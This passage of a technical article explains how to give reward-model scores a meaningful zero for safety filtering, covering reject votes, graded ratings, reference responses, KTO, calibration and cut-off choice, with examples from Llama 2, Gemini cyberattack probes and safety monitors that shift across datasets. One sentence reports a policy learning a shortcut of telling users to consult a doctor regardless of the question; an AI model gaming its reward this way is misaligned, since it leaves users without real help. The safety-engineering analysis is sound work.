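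In Rho and Lee's formula, resampling shifts every score by the same constant and leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, as long as the first and second responses have the same resampling ratio, although Rho and Lee say the scale of the scores changes too. A developer who has rebalanced the data and still knows the original shares can therefore add 0.69 back to each score, or weight each vote by Q/H during training.

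The formula applies when the data is resampled according to how annotators voted. Choosing which pairs to show annotators doesn't shift the zero if the model is correct, because the model predicts votes given the prompt and the responses shown. A developer who has too few rejections can therefore collect more votes on prompts that often produce unsafe answers.

Throwing away the rejections is the extreme case of rebalancing. H(0) is then zero, the last term of the formula grows without limit, and nothing fixes the level of the scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues excluded every "Neither response is valid" vote before training. This made sense for their purpose, because they wanted clean data for ranking and these votes don't help with that.

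Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also let annotators reject every response and also discarded those votes. The team collected more than 40,000 pairs and removed any pair that even one annotator had called invalid. If each of five annotators independently had a 10% chance of calling a pair invalid, this rule would remove 41% of the pairs. It also removes pairs on which annotators disagree about validity, which are the most informative about where zero lies. Keeping the invalid votes would still not have produced a safety boundary, because the team had filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before the annotators saw them.

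### When the assumptions fail

Under the model, the odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything don't depend on which other responses are shown. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it follows from giving each option independent noise. Rho and Lee consider it a tolerable approximation when all the responses answer the same prompt, but say that tasks with correlated options need a different noise model.

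Language models often give nearly the same answer twice, so correlated judgments are a realistic concern. Suppose half of annotators accept a response when they see it alone, which gives it a score of zero. If they see it beside an identical copy, the preference model predicts that only a third will reject both, because it treats the copy as a second chance to find something acceptable. But annotators who object to the response will also object to its copy, so half will still reject both. The two copies split the other half of the votes, and each gets a score of ln(0.25/0.50) = −0.69 instead of zero.

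Differences in tolerance between annotators cause a similar error. The model has one threshold C(x) for all annotators. Suppose half the annotators are strict, with a threshold 2 above the average, and half are lenient, with a threshold 2 below it. A response of average quality is still accepted half the time when it appears alone. When two such responses appear together, the lenient annotators reject both 6% of the time and the strict ones 79%, for an average of 42.5%.

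| Two responses that half of annotators would each accept alone | Choose first | Choose second | Reject both | Fitted score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, shared tolerance | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Strict and lenient annotators | 28.7% | 28.7% | 42.5% | −0.39 |
| Copies of the same answer | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.69 |

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone noticed the same pattern in elections and described it in *The Measurement of Value*, a talk he gave in 1952. In his example, three candidates are equally popular on average, but voters feel strongly about one, for or against, and mildly about the other two. Under the independence assumption each would get a third of the vote, but according to Thurstone the divisive candidate gets half and the others a quarter each. An outside option resembles the divisive candidate when tolerances vary a lot, because strict annotators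 nearly always choose it and lenient ones almost never do.

Both failures make a filter too strict in these examples, and both depend on how many responses annotators see at once, so the developer can check for them by showing some responses alone as well as in pairs. For each of these responses, the developer compares the share of annotators who accept it alone with σ(R), where R is the score fitted from the pairs. If the shares are consistently higher than σ(R), showing the responses in pairs has made the scores too low.

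There is some evidence that people disagree about when to reject every reply. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for deciding when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user's preferences. To check its materials, two annotators marked every acceptable reply out of four in each of 400 situations. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both did in only 20. They agreed on 87.72% of the individual replies. We can't tell from these totals whether one annotator was consistently stricter or both made occasional slips. Only a consistent difference in strictness would violate the assumption of a shared threshold.

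Even when annotators see only one response, a fitted score of zero means that half of them accept it. Suppose 80% of annotators accept a dosing answer and the other 20%, all pharmacists, reject it because the dose is dangerous. The answer's score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, well above zero. No change to the loss can fix this. The developer needs annotators who can recognise a dangerous dose, or a cut-off well above zero.

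The way the developer assigns annotators to prompts can bring back the uneven offsets that the outside option was meant to remove. If strict annotators judge all the dosing questions and lenient ones judge all the cleaning questions, the difference in their strictness will look like a difference between the prompts. The developer can prevent this by assigning annotators at random or by giving each annotator a separate threshold in the model. Separate thresholds work only if annotators share enough prompts for the developer to tell a strict annotator from a bad batch of responses.

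Annotators' tolerance can also drift during data collection, as it seems to have done on Chatbot Arena, where Chen and colleagues measured a rise in the rejection rate of 1.71 percentage points a month. If annotators initially reject both of two equally good responses 17% of the time, and that rate rises at the same pace, each response's fitted score falls from 0.89 to 0.29 in six months, although the responses stay the same.

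Rho and Lee's experiment can't show how often these assumptions fail with people, because its annotators were simulated. A sentiment classifier scored continuations of film reviews from −1 to 1. The researchers added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to a fixed zero for the outside option, then recorded the option with the highest result as the vote. The simulated annotators therefore shared one threshold and had independent noise. The experiment shows that, when votes follow the model, a small network can learn a useful zero from 10,000 of them, and that this zero can reduce false acceptances in best-of-N sampling.

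### Older ways of finding a zero

Psychologists faced the problem of the missing zero long before reward models existed. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Ulf Böckenholt, 2004) offers three methods for finding the zero by comparing nested models, which are pairs in which the simpler model is a special case of the other. A developer can use the same kind of comparison to check whether annotators differ in tolerance, by fitting the outside-option model once with a shared threshold and once with a threshold for each annotator, then seeing whether the second version predicts new votes noticeably better.

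Thurstone's own solution used birthday presents. He asked several hundred people which of two gifts they would rather receive, and whether they would prefer gifts A and B together to gift C alone. If the value of two gifts together is the sum of their separate values, these comparisons determine the zero of the scale. Suppose they put A at 3, B at 4 and the pair at 5, on a scale whose zero is off by an unknown amount c. The true values are then 3 − c, 4 − c and 5 − c, and the first two must add up to the third. So c is 2, A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and the pair is worth 3.

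Thurstone thought that diminishing returns would be too small to notice with only four or five objects. He later reported, in the introduction to his collected papers on subjective measurement, that the experiment had located the zero and shown that the values were additive. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published the experiment in 1957.

The method doesn't carry over well to responses. Two gifts are better than one, but a parent who receives two answers about a dose will follow only one, and a correct answer doesn't cancel out the harm of one that recommends an overdose.

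Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, measured four of the same gifts without combining them. They asked people to choose between lotteries and defined zero as receiving nothing. A lottery can locate that zero because it gives either a gift or nothing, with known probabilities. For example, if someone is indifferent between gift B and an even chance of gift A or nothing, B is worth half as much as A. If A is also worth 1.5 units more than B, based on comparisons, A is worth 3 units and B 1.5.

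"Receiving nothing" is close to the outside option, but an annotator for a chatbot might reasonably ask what the parent gets if both responses are rejected. A parent who gets no answer may guess the dose. Telling annotators what would happen after a rejection, such as a message referring the parent to a pharmacist, makes them more likely to have the same alternative in mind.

Market researchers have a method that fits safety annotation better. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1987, people see a small set of items and pick the best and the worst. With four items, those two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so in the anchored version people also say whether all, some or none of the items are good enough.

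An annotator would pick the safest and the least safe of the four dosing responses, then say whether all, some or none of the four are safe. In the mixed world, "some" puts A above the boundary and D below it, but leaves B and C unlabelled. In the dangerous world, "none" puts all four below the boundary.

The follow-up question works even better with pairs, because every answer labels both responses. The annotator picks the safer response and then says whether both, one or neither is safe. If only one is safe, it is the one the annotator picked. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, this would identify the 1,800 unsafe responses that lost to safe ones, along with the 200 that a reject button would have caught. The developer then has a ranking and two safety labels for each pair, and can train on them with the cost model's loss.

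## Using graded ratings or a fixed reference response

Besides collecting yes-or-no judgements, such as safety labels and votes to reject, developers can ask annotators for grades, compare every response with one fixed response, or treat the winners and losers of ordinary comparisons as if they were labelled. Each of these three methods gives a score of zero a definite meaning, but only some place it at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

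### Ordered grades

Suppose annotators grade each dosing answer as dangerous, doubtful or safe. An ordinal model gives every response a score r and divides the scale with two cut-points, c₁ and c₂. The probability of "dangerous" is σ(c₁ − r), and the probability of either "dangerous" or "doubtful" is σ(c₂ − r). With cut-points at 0 and 2, 27% of annotators would grade a response that scores 1 as dangerous, 46% as doubtful and 27% as safe.

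Training fits the scores and the cut-points together. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the predictions, so the developer can set c₁ to zero. A response that scores zero is then one that half of annotators would call dangerous. A more cautious developer can use c₂ as the boundary. If all prompts share the same cut-points, the grades also fix the prompts' offsets relative to each other. With only two grades, this is equivalent to using a safety label.

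*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses grades whose cut-points the researchers fixed in advance. Their reward model is a language model with instructions that describe scores of 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good. The probabilities it gives to the numerals 1 to 9, rescaled to sum to 1, form a distribution over the response's score. If p_c is this distribution for the chosen response and p_r for the rejected one, the probability that the chosen response scores higher is

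P = Σ_s p_c(s) Σ_{t<s} p_r(t).

Training on comparisons maximises the logarithm of P. The final score is the average of the distribution.

Even on this bounded scale, comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to score 3 or 4, and the rejected one 2 or 3. P is then 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 if both distributions move up by four points, from "bad" towards "good". Without grades, only the instructions and what the language model had already learned about scoring constrain the level.

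The researchers therefore graded each response as good, normal or bad and counted only the scores that fit the grades. If both responses are bad, scores of 3 and 2 count, but scores of 7 and 6 do not. When the two grades differ, every permitted combination of scores would count equally, so training would not separate the scores any further. The researchers widened the permitted region so that training would keep separating them, and call the method Region Flooding Tuning.

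They trained models on about 130,000 examples from two public preference datasets. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter version. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, measured here on the three grades.

| Test | Comparisons only | Comparisons and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four ranking benchmarks | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Safety part of RewardBench | 89.6% | 89.2% |
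| PPE Correctness | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| Calibration error | 10.62% | 5.18% |

The grades barely improved ranking but halved the calibration error, and calibration matters more than ranking for a filter. Experts picked 100 good and 100 bad responses, and the graded model mostly scored the good ones 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3. These were clear cases, though, and a boundary is hardest to place among doubtful ones.

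These grades set a fixed boundary, but it is based on general quality. GPT-4o scored each response on qualities such as instruction-following, truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers turned the average into a grade. A fluent response that recommends an overdose could score 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, for an average of 3.7, which could easily count as "normal". The researchers marked incorrect answers as bad by hand, but only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. A developer who wants a safety boundary would have to define the grades by safety alone.

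The researchers also moved the boundaries between the grades, and the benchmark average changed by only 0.1 points. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the benchmarks test ranking, so a misplaced boundary would hardly affect the scores.

A separate test on role-play dialogues, with grades from human experts, is more relevant to filtering. The best model's top-scoring response was at least "normal" for 59.3% of 500 questions. For the other 41%, best-of-N would have returned a bad response, although some of those questions may have had no better response available.

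### Comparing every response with a fixed one

A developer can also anchor the scale to a reference response y_ref, such as a standard refusal. Subtracting its score from the scores of all other responses to the same prompt removes the offset, because both scores contain it. A response then scores zero if annotators would split evenly between it and the reference.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, go one step further and train the policy on

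u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to the reference, so σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) is the probability that it is good. They want the policy to produce each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) P(good)^(1/β), which favours responses that are likely to be good. RLHF with a score u produces each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(u/β). These distributions match when u = log P(good), which is the formula above.

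The logarithm limits how much a policy gains from improving an already good response. The table shows how much more probable the better of two responses becomes relative to the worse one, with β = 1.

| Chance of beating the reference | Factor with the raw score | Factor with the transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% against 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 99% against 99.9% | 10 | 1.01 |

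With raw scores, a barely noticeable improvement to a good response counts about as much as a large improvement to a poor one. The transformed score focuses training on the poor responses, which is what a safety developer wants.

The transformation also changes how scores for different qualities combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating its reference on harmlessness and 90% on helpfulness, and another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to almost the same total. The transformed scores are log probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, a ratio of about 1.8. Treating these products as the chance of beating the reference on both qualities assumes that, for a given response, the judgements of harmlessness and helpfulness are independent.

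With this transform, high helpfulness can still make up for low harmlessness. A response with 45% on harmlessness and 99% on helpfulness narrowly beats one with 90% and 45%, because the products are 0.446 and 0.405. The transform makes a fluent but unsafe response less attractive without ruling it out.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with both kinds of score. At the same distance from the starting model, the transformed score gave higher win rates for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also reduced a shortcut in which the policy learns to tell people to consult a doctor whatever they ask. All the win rates compare the trained policy with the starting model, so they measure how much the policy improved, not whether its responses are acceptable.

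As a check, they applied the log-sigmoid transform without subtracting a reference score, which treats a raw score of zero as the reference on every prompt. On the helpfulness task, this did worse than using the raw scores. One reason they give is that the raw scores have a free offset.

### When a refusal is the wrong reference

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. Whether this puts zero at the boundary depends on how safe the refusal itself is. If a(x, y) is a response's true acceptability and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model,

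r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = a(x, y) − a(x, y_ref).

Zero is the correct threshold only if the reference response lies exactly on the boundary. Suppose refusing the dosing question is safe, with an acceptability of 1. In the mixed world, response B has an acceptability of 0.5, so its anchored score is −0.5 and the filter blocks a correct dose.

The error is more dangerous when refusing does harm. Suppose the parent reports that the child has swallowed a whole bottle of painkillers and asks what to do. "I can't answer that" could delay treatment, so its acceptability might be −2. If a reply that suggests waiting until morning has an acceptability of −1.5, its anchored score is +0.5 and it passes.

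The developer can correct the zero point by having several annotators label the reference response. If 73% label it safe, its acceptability is about 1 in log-odds, so the boundary lies 1 below it. The acceptability of a standard refusal depends on the prompt, even though its text is fixed, so a live filter would have to predict it for every new question. The training comparisons also need to include refusals, or the reward model's scores for them will be unreliable.

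The policy's own typical response can also be the reference. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt and used the 85th percentile of their scores, estimated by a model that predicts the mean and spread for each prompt. For best-of-N sampling on both helpfulness and harmlessness, they used the starting model's median score for each, which replaced the refusal as the reference for harmlessness. A harmlessness score above zero then means "more harmless than usual", which is the same weakness that centring the scores has.

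### Classifying winners and losers

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss that works with any ordinary classifier. The developer splits each comparison into two examples, labels each response by whether it was preferred, and trains a classifier to predict that label from the response alone. The reward score is the classifier's log-odds that the response was preferred.

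This score has a definite zero, which is the score of a response that wins half of its comparisons against the opponents in the dataset. If each dosing response meets the other three equally often, A wins 85% of its comparisons, B 63%, C 37% and D 15%. Their scores are 1.77, 0.52, −0.52 and −1.77.

The scores are the same in the mixed world and the dangerous world. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so exactly half the marks on each prompt are wins, however many of the responses are unsafe. The zero point also depends on which responses are compared. If B had been compared only with A, it would have won 27% of the time and scored −1. These scores can be good enough for ranking, which is what Sun and colleagues want them for, but a positive score means only that a response usually beats the others it is compared with.

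### Marking single responses desirable or undesirable

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate a single response without comparing it to another. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a policy directly on these ratings. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

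As in DPO, a response's score is s = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which rises as training makes the response more probable. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. Training maximises the sum of λ_D σ(β(s − z₀)) over desirable responses and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − s)) over undesirable ones. The parameter β sets how quickly the gains level off, and λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of response.

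Although the marks may record acceptability, z₀ is not the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The KL divergence is the average of s over the policy's own responses, so at least one response to every prompt must score z₀ or higher, even if every possible response is unsafe. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every response scores zero.

In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ once per small batch rather than for each prompt. They pair each prompt in the batch with another prompt's response, average the resulting scores and replace a negative average with zero. They say z₀ serves only to control where the loss levels off. *SLIME* (2026) describes the same estimate, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a reference point for the same purpose.

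The marks may not show whether a response is acceptable, either. The standard datasets contain comparisons, so Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every preferred response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. In the dangerous world, this would mark half of the overdoses as desirable.

KTO nevertheless matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one dataset, KTO beat DPO even when trained on only one response per prompt, which left it with 72% less data. The tests measured general quality and problem-solving, so they don't show whether a policy trained with KTO stays on the safe side of a boundary.

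The levelling-off can help or hurt safety training. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO largely ignores examples with extreme scores, which helps when those examples are mislabelled. But an unsafe response that has become far more probable also has an extreme score, so KTO corrects it only weakly. With their usual β of 0.1, the correction for an unsafe response scoring 50 above z₀ is about 38 times weaker than for one at z₀. For tasks such as preventing toxicity, they suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight, which strengthens all of their corrections but doesn't remove this imbalance.

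The same loss has a more useful zero when it trains a classifier. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies it to a model that outputs a probability p that a response is desirable, with a constant reference of 0.5. The quantity s − z₀ then simplifies to (1 − p) log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when p is 0.5. If the marks are safety labels, zero separates responses whose predicted probability of being safe is above 0.5 from those below it. A developer can therefore train the policy with KTO, train a separate classifier on the same marks, and use the classifier as the filter.

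### Why margins and ties leave the zero free

Annotators often say how much better one response is, and a developer can use this by requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m).

The margin m might be 0 for "slightly better" and 2 for "much better". It gives the model information about how far apart the two scores should be, but adding the same constant to both scores still leaves their difference unchanged.

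Another version multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight. In the role-play experiment, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gave a pair a weight of 10 if one response was good and the other bad, 3 if the grades were adjacent and 1 if they were the same. On a mixture of role-play and general data, this raised ranking accuracy from 73.8% to 75.3%. But two good responses get the same weight as two bad ones, so the weighting discards the information that would have located a boundary.

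Ties work in a similar way. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 by requiring the winner to be ahead by a threshold η:

P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j − η), P(j over i) = σ(r_j − r_i − η),

with the remaining probability going to a tie. If η is 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and A and B, whose scores differ by 1, tie 20% of the time. Roger Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of i winning, j winning or a tie proportional to p_i, p_j and ν√(p_i p_j), where ν sets how common ties are. Multiplying all the strengths by a constant multiplies all three terms equally, so the probabilities don't change.

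Both models estimate how large a difference has to be before annotators notice it. They predict the same share of ties for two equally good doses as for two equally dangerous ones.

### Are absolute ratings reliable enough?

Grades and safety labels bring back the inconsistency that led developers to choose comparisons. If these absolute judgements are too noisy, the boundary they supply may not be very useful.

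Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this worry in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The same 100 people had rated these pairs, and 36% of the 673 paired ratings differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

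The 36% overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs differed in meaning and a careful annotator should have rated them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Many of the smaller differences wouldn't affect a safety label, since an annotator who gives 70 and then 90 has called the prompt harmful both times.

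More seriously, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging can't fix this difference. If each rating has an independent random error of 15 points, averaging nine ratings reduces that error to 5 but doesn't reduce a bias the annotators share.

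It isn't clear which majority was right. An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. The annotators rated prompts, not responses, so the figures may not carry over to judging whether a particular dose is safe.

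The study also doesn't test whether the same people would have been more consistent when comparing prompts. Other evidence suggests that the format matters a great deal. The BeaverTails annotators, for example, agreed more often on safety labels than on harmlessness rankings. The two results don't conflict, because BeaverTails measured agreement between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues measured whether the same person gives the same answer twice.

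A developer who needs a boundary therefore has to accept some noise in absolute judgements. Coarse grades with written definitions should reduce it, and the developer can measure what remains by repeating some items in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite older experiments in which people chose one option in a direct comparison but rated the other higher. So a developer who trains on both kinds of judgement should have annotators grade some of the pairs they compare, and check how often the preferred response gets the lower grade.

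## Choosing the cut-off and measuring its errors

A developer who already has a Bradley-Terry reward model may not need to retrain it. The developer can label some responses as safe or unsafe, find the score at which the labels change, and put the cut-off there. This works only if the offsets are similar across prompts and the labelled responses resemble those the filter will be used on. The developer can test the first condition by comparing rankings within and between prompts.

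The boundary still comes from the labels, and the comparisons supply only the scale on which the developer marks it.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The developer first fits a calibration curve, which converts a score r into the probability that a response is safe. The simplest choice is

P(safe | r) = σ(a r + b).

The number a sets how steeply the probability rises with the score, and b sets where it passes 50%. Suppose the developer labels many dosing responses in the mixed world and the best fit is a = 2 and b = −1. The curve gives response A a 95% chance of being safe, B 73%, C 27% and D 5%, and it passes 50% at a score of 0.5. In the dangerous world, the best fit might be a = 2 and b = −5. The curve would then pass 50% at a score of 2.5, and even A would have a 27% chance of being safe.

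If the developer retrains the reward model and every score rises by 3, refitting the curve changes b from −1 to −7 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A curve is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often responses are safe. For example, about 80% of the responses given an 80% probability of safety should be safe. To check this, the developer can sort fresh labelled responses into ten groups by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its share of safe labels. If the logistic curve fits badly, the developer can instead use isotonic regression, which fits a step function and assumes only that the probability of safety never falls as the score rises, but usually needs more labels.

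A single curve uses the same a and b for every prompt, so it can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. Fitting a separate curve for each topic can help if the offsets are similar within each topic and the developer has enough labels for each one.

### Weighing false acceptances against false rejections

The 50% point is the right cut-off only if withholding a safe response is as bad as accepting an unsafe one. Suppose a false acceptance costs c_A and a false rejection costs c_R. Accepting a response with probability p of being safe has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_A, and withholding it has an expected cost of p c_R. Accepting is therefore better when

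p ≥ c_A / (c_A + c_R).

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the developer should require a 90% chance of safety. On the mixed world's curve, that puts the cut-off at a score of 1.6, so the filter accepts A and withholds B, even though B is probably safe.

The costs can also vary between questions. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a cost of L that depends on the question, and an unnecessary refusal a cost of C_R. Answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L and refusing has a value of −C_R, so answering is better when

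p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L).

With C_R = 2, the required chance of being right is 50% when the penalty for a mistake is 5, and 97% when the penalty is 100. By the same reasoning, an answer about dosing should have a stricter cut-off than advice about crayon, even if both are equally likely to be safe.

The developer then counts the errors on responses not used to fit the curve or choose the cut-off. The table shows invented results for two cut-offs on 900 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones.

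| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses withheld | 70 | 90 |
| Unsafe responses accepted (false acceptances) | 30 | 10 |
| Safe responses withheld (false rejections) | 20 | 90 |
| Safe responses accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Precision: share of withheld responses that are unsafe | 78% | 50% |
| Recall: share of unsafe responses withheld | 70% | 90% |
| False-positive rate: share of safe responses withheld | 2.2% | 10% |

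The strict cut-off prevents 20 false acceptances but causes 70 more false rejections. It is better if one false acceptance is more than 3.5 times as bad as one false rejection.

Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are. If only 1% of responses are unsafe in ordinary use, the strict cut-off withholds 90 unsafe responses and 990 safe ones out of every 10,000, so its precision drops from 50% to 8%. Changing the mix of safe and unsafe responses does not by itself change recall or the false-positive rate, so these figures are more reliable than precision when carried over from a test set with extra unsafe examples.

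The developer should also count the errors separately for each type of prompt. Suppose 20 of the 100 unsafe responses recommend overdoses, and all ten that the strict cut-off misses are among them. Recall is then 90% overall but 50% on those 20. Estimates of recall are also less certain when there are few unsafe responses. The standard error is 3 percentage points for a recall of 90% measured on 100 unsafe responses, and 11 points for a recall of 50% measured on 20.

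### How Meta and Google set theirs

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. In RLHF, it used the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if the prompt had been tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's own safety test set, this cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. For every 100 unsafe responses, it caught 55, missed 45 and wrongly flagged about 7 safe ones.

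Missing 45% would be poor for a filter between the language model and a parent. It mattered less here because the tagged prompts didn't depend on the cut-off.

The safety score in this rule is the output of the logistic function, so 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. In a pure Bradley-Terry model, that raw score would depend on an arbitrary offset. But Meta added a loss term that trained Llama 2's safety model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, so the safety labels partly fixed the offset. The added term raised the share of unsafe responses caught at a cut-off of 0.5 (a raw score of zero) from 73.0% to 90.4%.

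Meta also asked three annotators to grade answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward scores were well calibrated against the grades overall. It took this as support for using the scores on single responses, even though the model was trained on pairs. But the scores could match the grades well on average and still match them poorly on particular topics, so the check doesn't show that one cut-off suited every kind of prompt.

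*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a more recent procedure. The team built probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes classify prompts instead of responses, but they also need a cut-off. The team chose the one that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks.

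These weights apply to error rates, and attacks are rare, so each missed attack counts for more than the weights may suggest. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests. If one in 100 is an attack, it counts as much as only about 10. A developer who copies the weights without knowing how common attacks are has therefore not decided how much a missed attack matters.

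Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two cut-offs. It accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends those in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The dosing developer could similarly have a pharmacist review only the answers near the boundary.

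Another way to avoid weighting each error is to set a limit on refusals of harmless prompts and catch as many harmful ones as possible within it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares two filters on XSTest, both tuned to refuse 4.0% of the harmless prompts. The filter with a single cut-off let the language model answer 14.5% of the harmful prompts. A version with two cut-offs on the prompt and another for reviewing responses reduced this to 12.5%, while reviewing 3.0% of all requests. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts, so the difference is four prompts.

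The refusal rate also exceeded the budget on held-out prompts, which is unsurprising. A rate of 4% on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts is only ten prompts, and its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points.

### When the cut-off meets different traffic

Even a precisely estimated cut-off can fail on a different population of users. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 benign messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With the same cut-offs, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Cut-offs that flagged 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages would have flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

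With 10,000 messages, chance would rarely move a rate of 1% by more than 0.2 points, so the shift reflects a difference in the messages, even though both collections contain ordinary conversations and the researchers filtered them in the same way. The shift could easily be larger for a dosing filter calibrated on textbook questions and then used on hurried messages from parents.

The developer can monitor the filter in use with little effort by tracking the share of responses it withholds. A sudden change in that share is a reason to label a fresh sample. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in unsafe responses and a drop in recall can cancel each other out.

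### Cut-offs set by convention

Some cut-offs are chosen for convenience instead of from labels. Classifiers that output a probability usually use 0.5. *Llama Guard* (2023) applied this cut-off to five systems that classified the same prompts. Recall ranged from 0.22 for Google's Perspective API to 0.95 for GPT-4. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard had almost the same precision, 0.87 and 0.88, but recall of 0.25 and 0.86. The categories of harm were Llama Guard's own, which put systems built for other policies at a disadvantage. Even so, the results show that 0.5 on one system's scale can be a far stricter standard than 0.5 on another's.

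Other conventions define the cut-off relative to particular policies. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) fitted Bradley-Terry rewards for safety and helpfulness to the PKU-SafeRLHF data, then maximised the safety reward subject to a minimum average helpfulness. They set the minimum at 70% of the way from the starting policy's average to that of a policy that always picks the more helpful response.

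This rule would be easy to satisfy in either world if it were applied to the safety of the dosing responses. The starting policy has an average score of 0.5 and a policy that always returns A has a score of 2, so the minimum average score is 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.55. A policy that just meets this minimum has an average acceptability of 1.05 in the mixed world and −0.95 in the dangerous world, where it recommends only overdoses.

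The 70% rule has the advantage that adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it, because the minimum and the policy's average move together. For the same reason, it can't locate a boundary. Latham and Moharrami themselves say that an absolute minimum needs a reward with a specified zero, and that their 70% is not an externally calibrated floor.

In *UtilityBench*, the convention is the median. Lei and colleagues needed a cost for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions, so language models picked the most and least consequential errors from sets of four questions. A Bradley-Terry fit to these choices gave each question a score η, and the researchers converted it into a cost:

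L = 2 exp(η − median η).

The comparisons determine the ratio between two questions' costs, but the median cost of 2 is a choice, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. They base it on findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The choice greatly affects the rule for answering. For a question of median cost, C_R = 2, the rule requires a probability of (2 − 2)/3 = 0 that the answer is correct, so it recommends answering an answerable question even if the answer is almost certainly wrong. If the researchers had set the median cost at 20, which fits the comparisons equally well, the rule would require 86% for the same question.

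The researchers checked the scale against 25 human annotators and found a rank correlation of 0.71 on 1,500 questions. This supports the order of the costs but can't support the cut-off of 2, because multiplying every cost by ten would leave the ranks unchanged.

Such conventions are harmless for comparing models, but they cause problems when someone treats the resulting number as a safety standard, because it would match one only by coincidence.

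### Why best-of-N needs a higher cut-off

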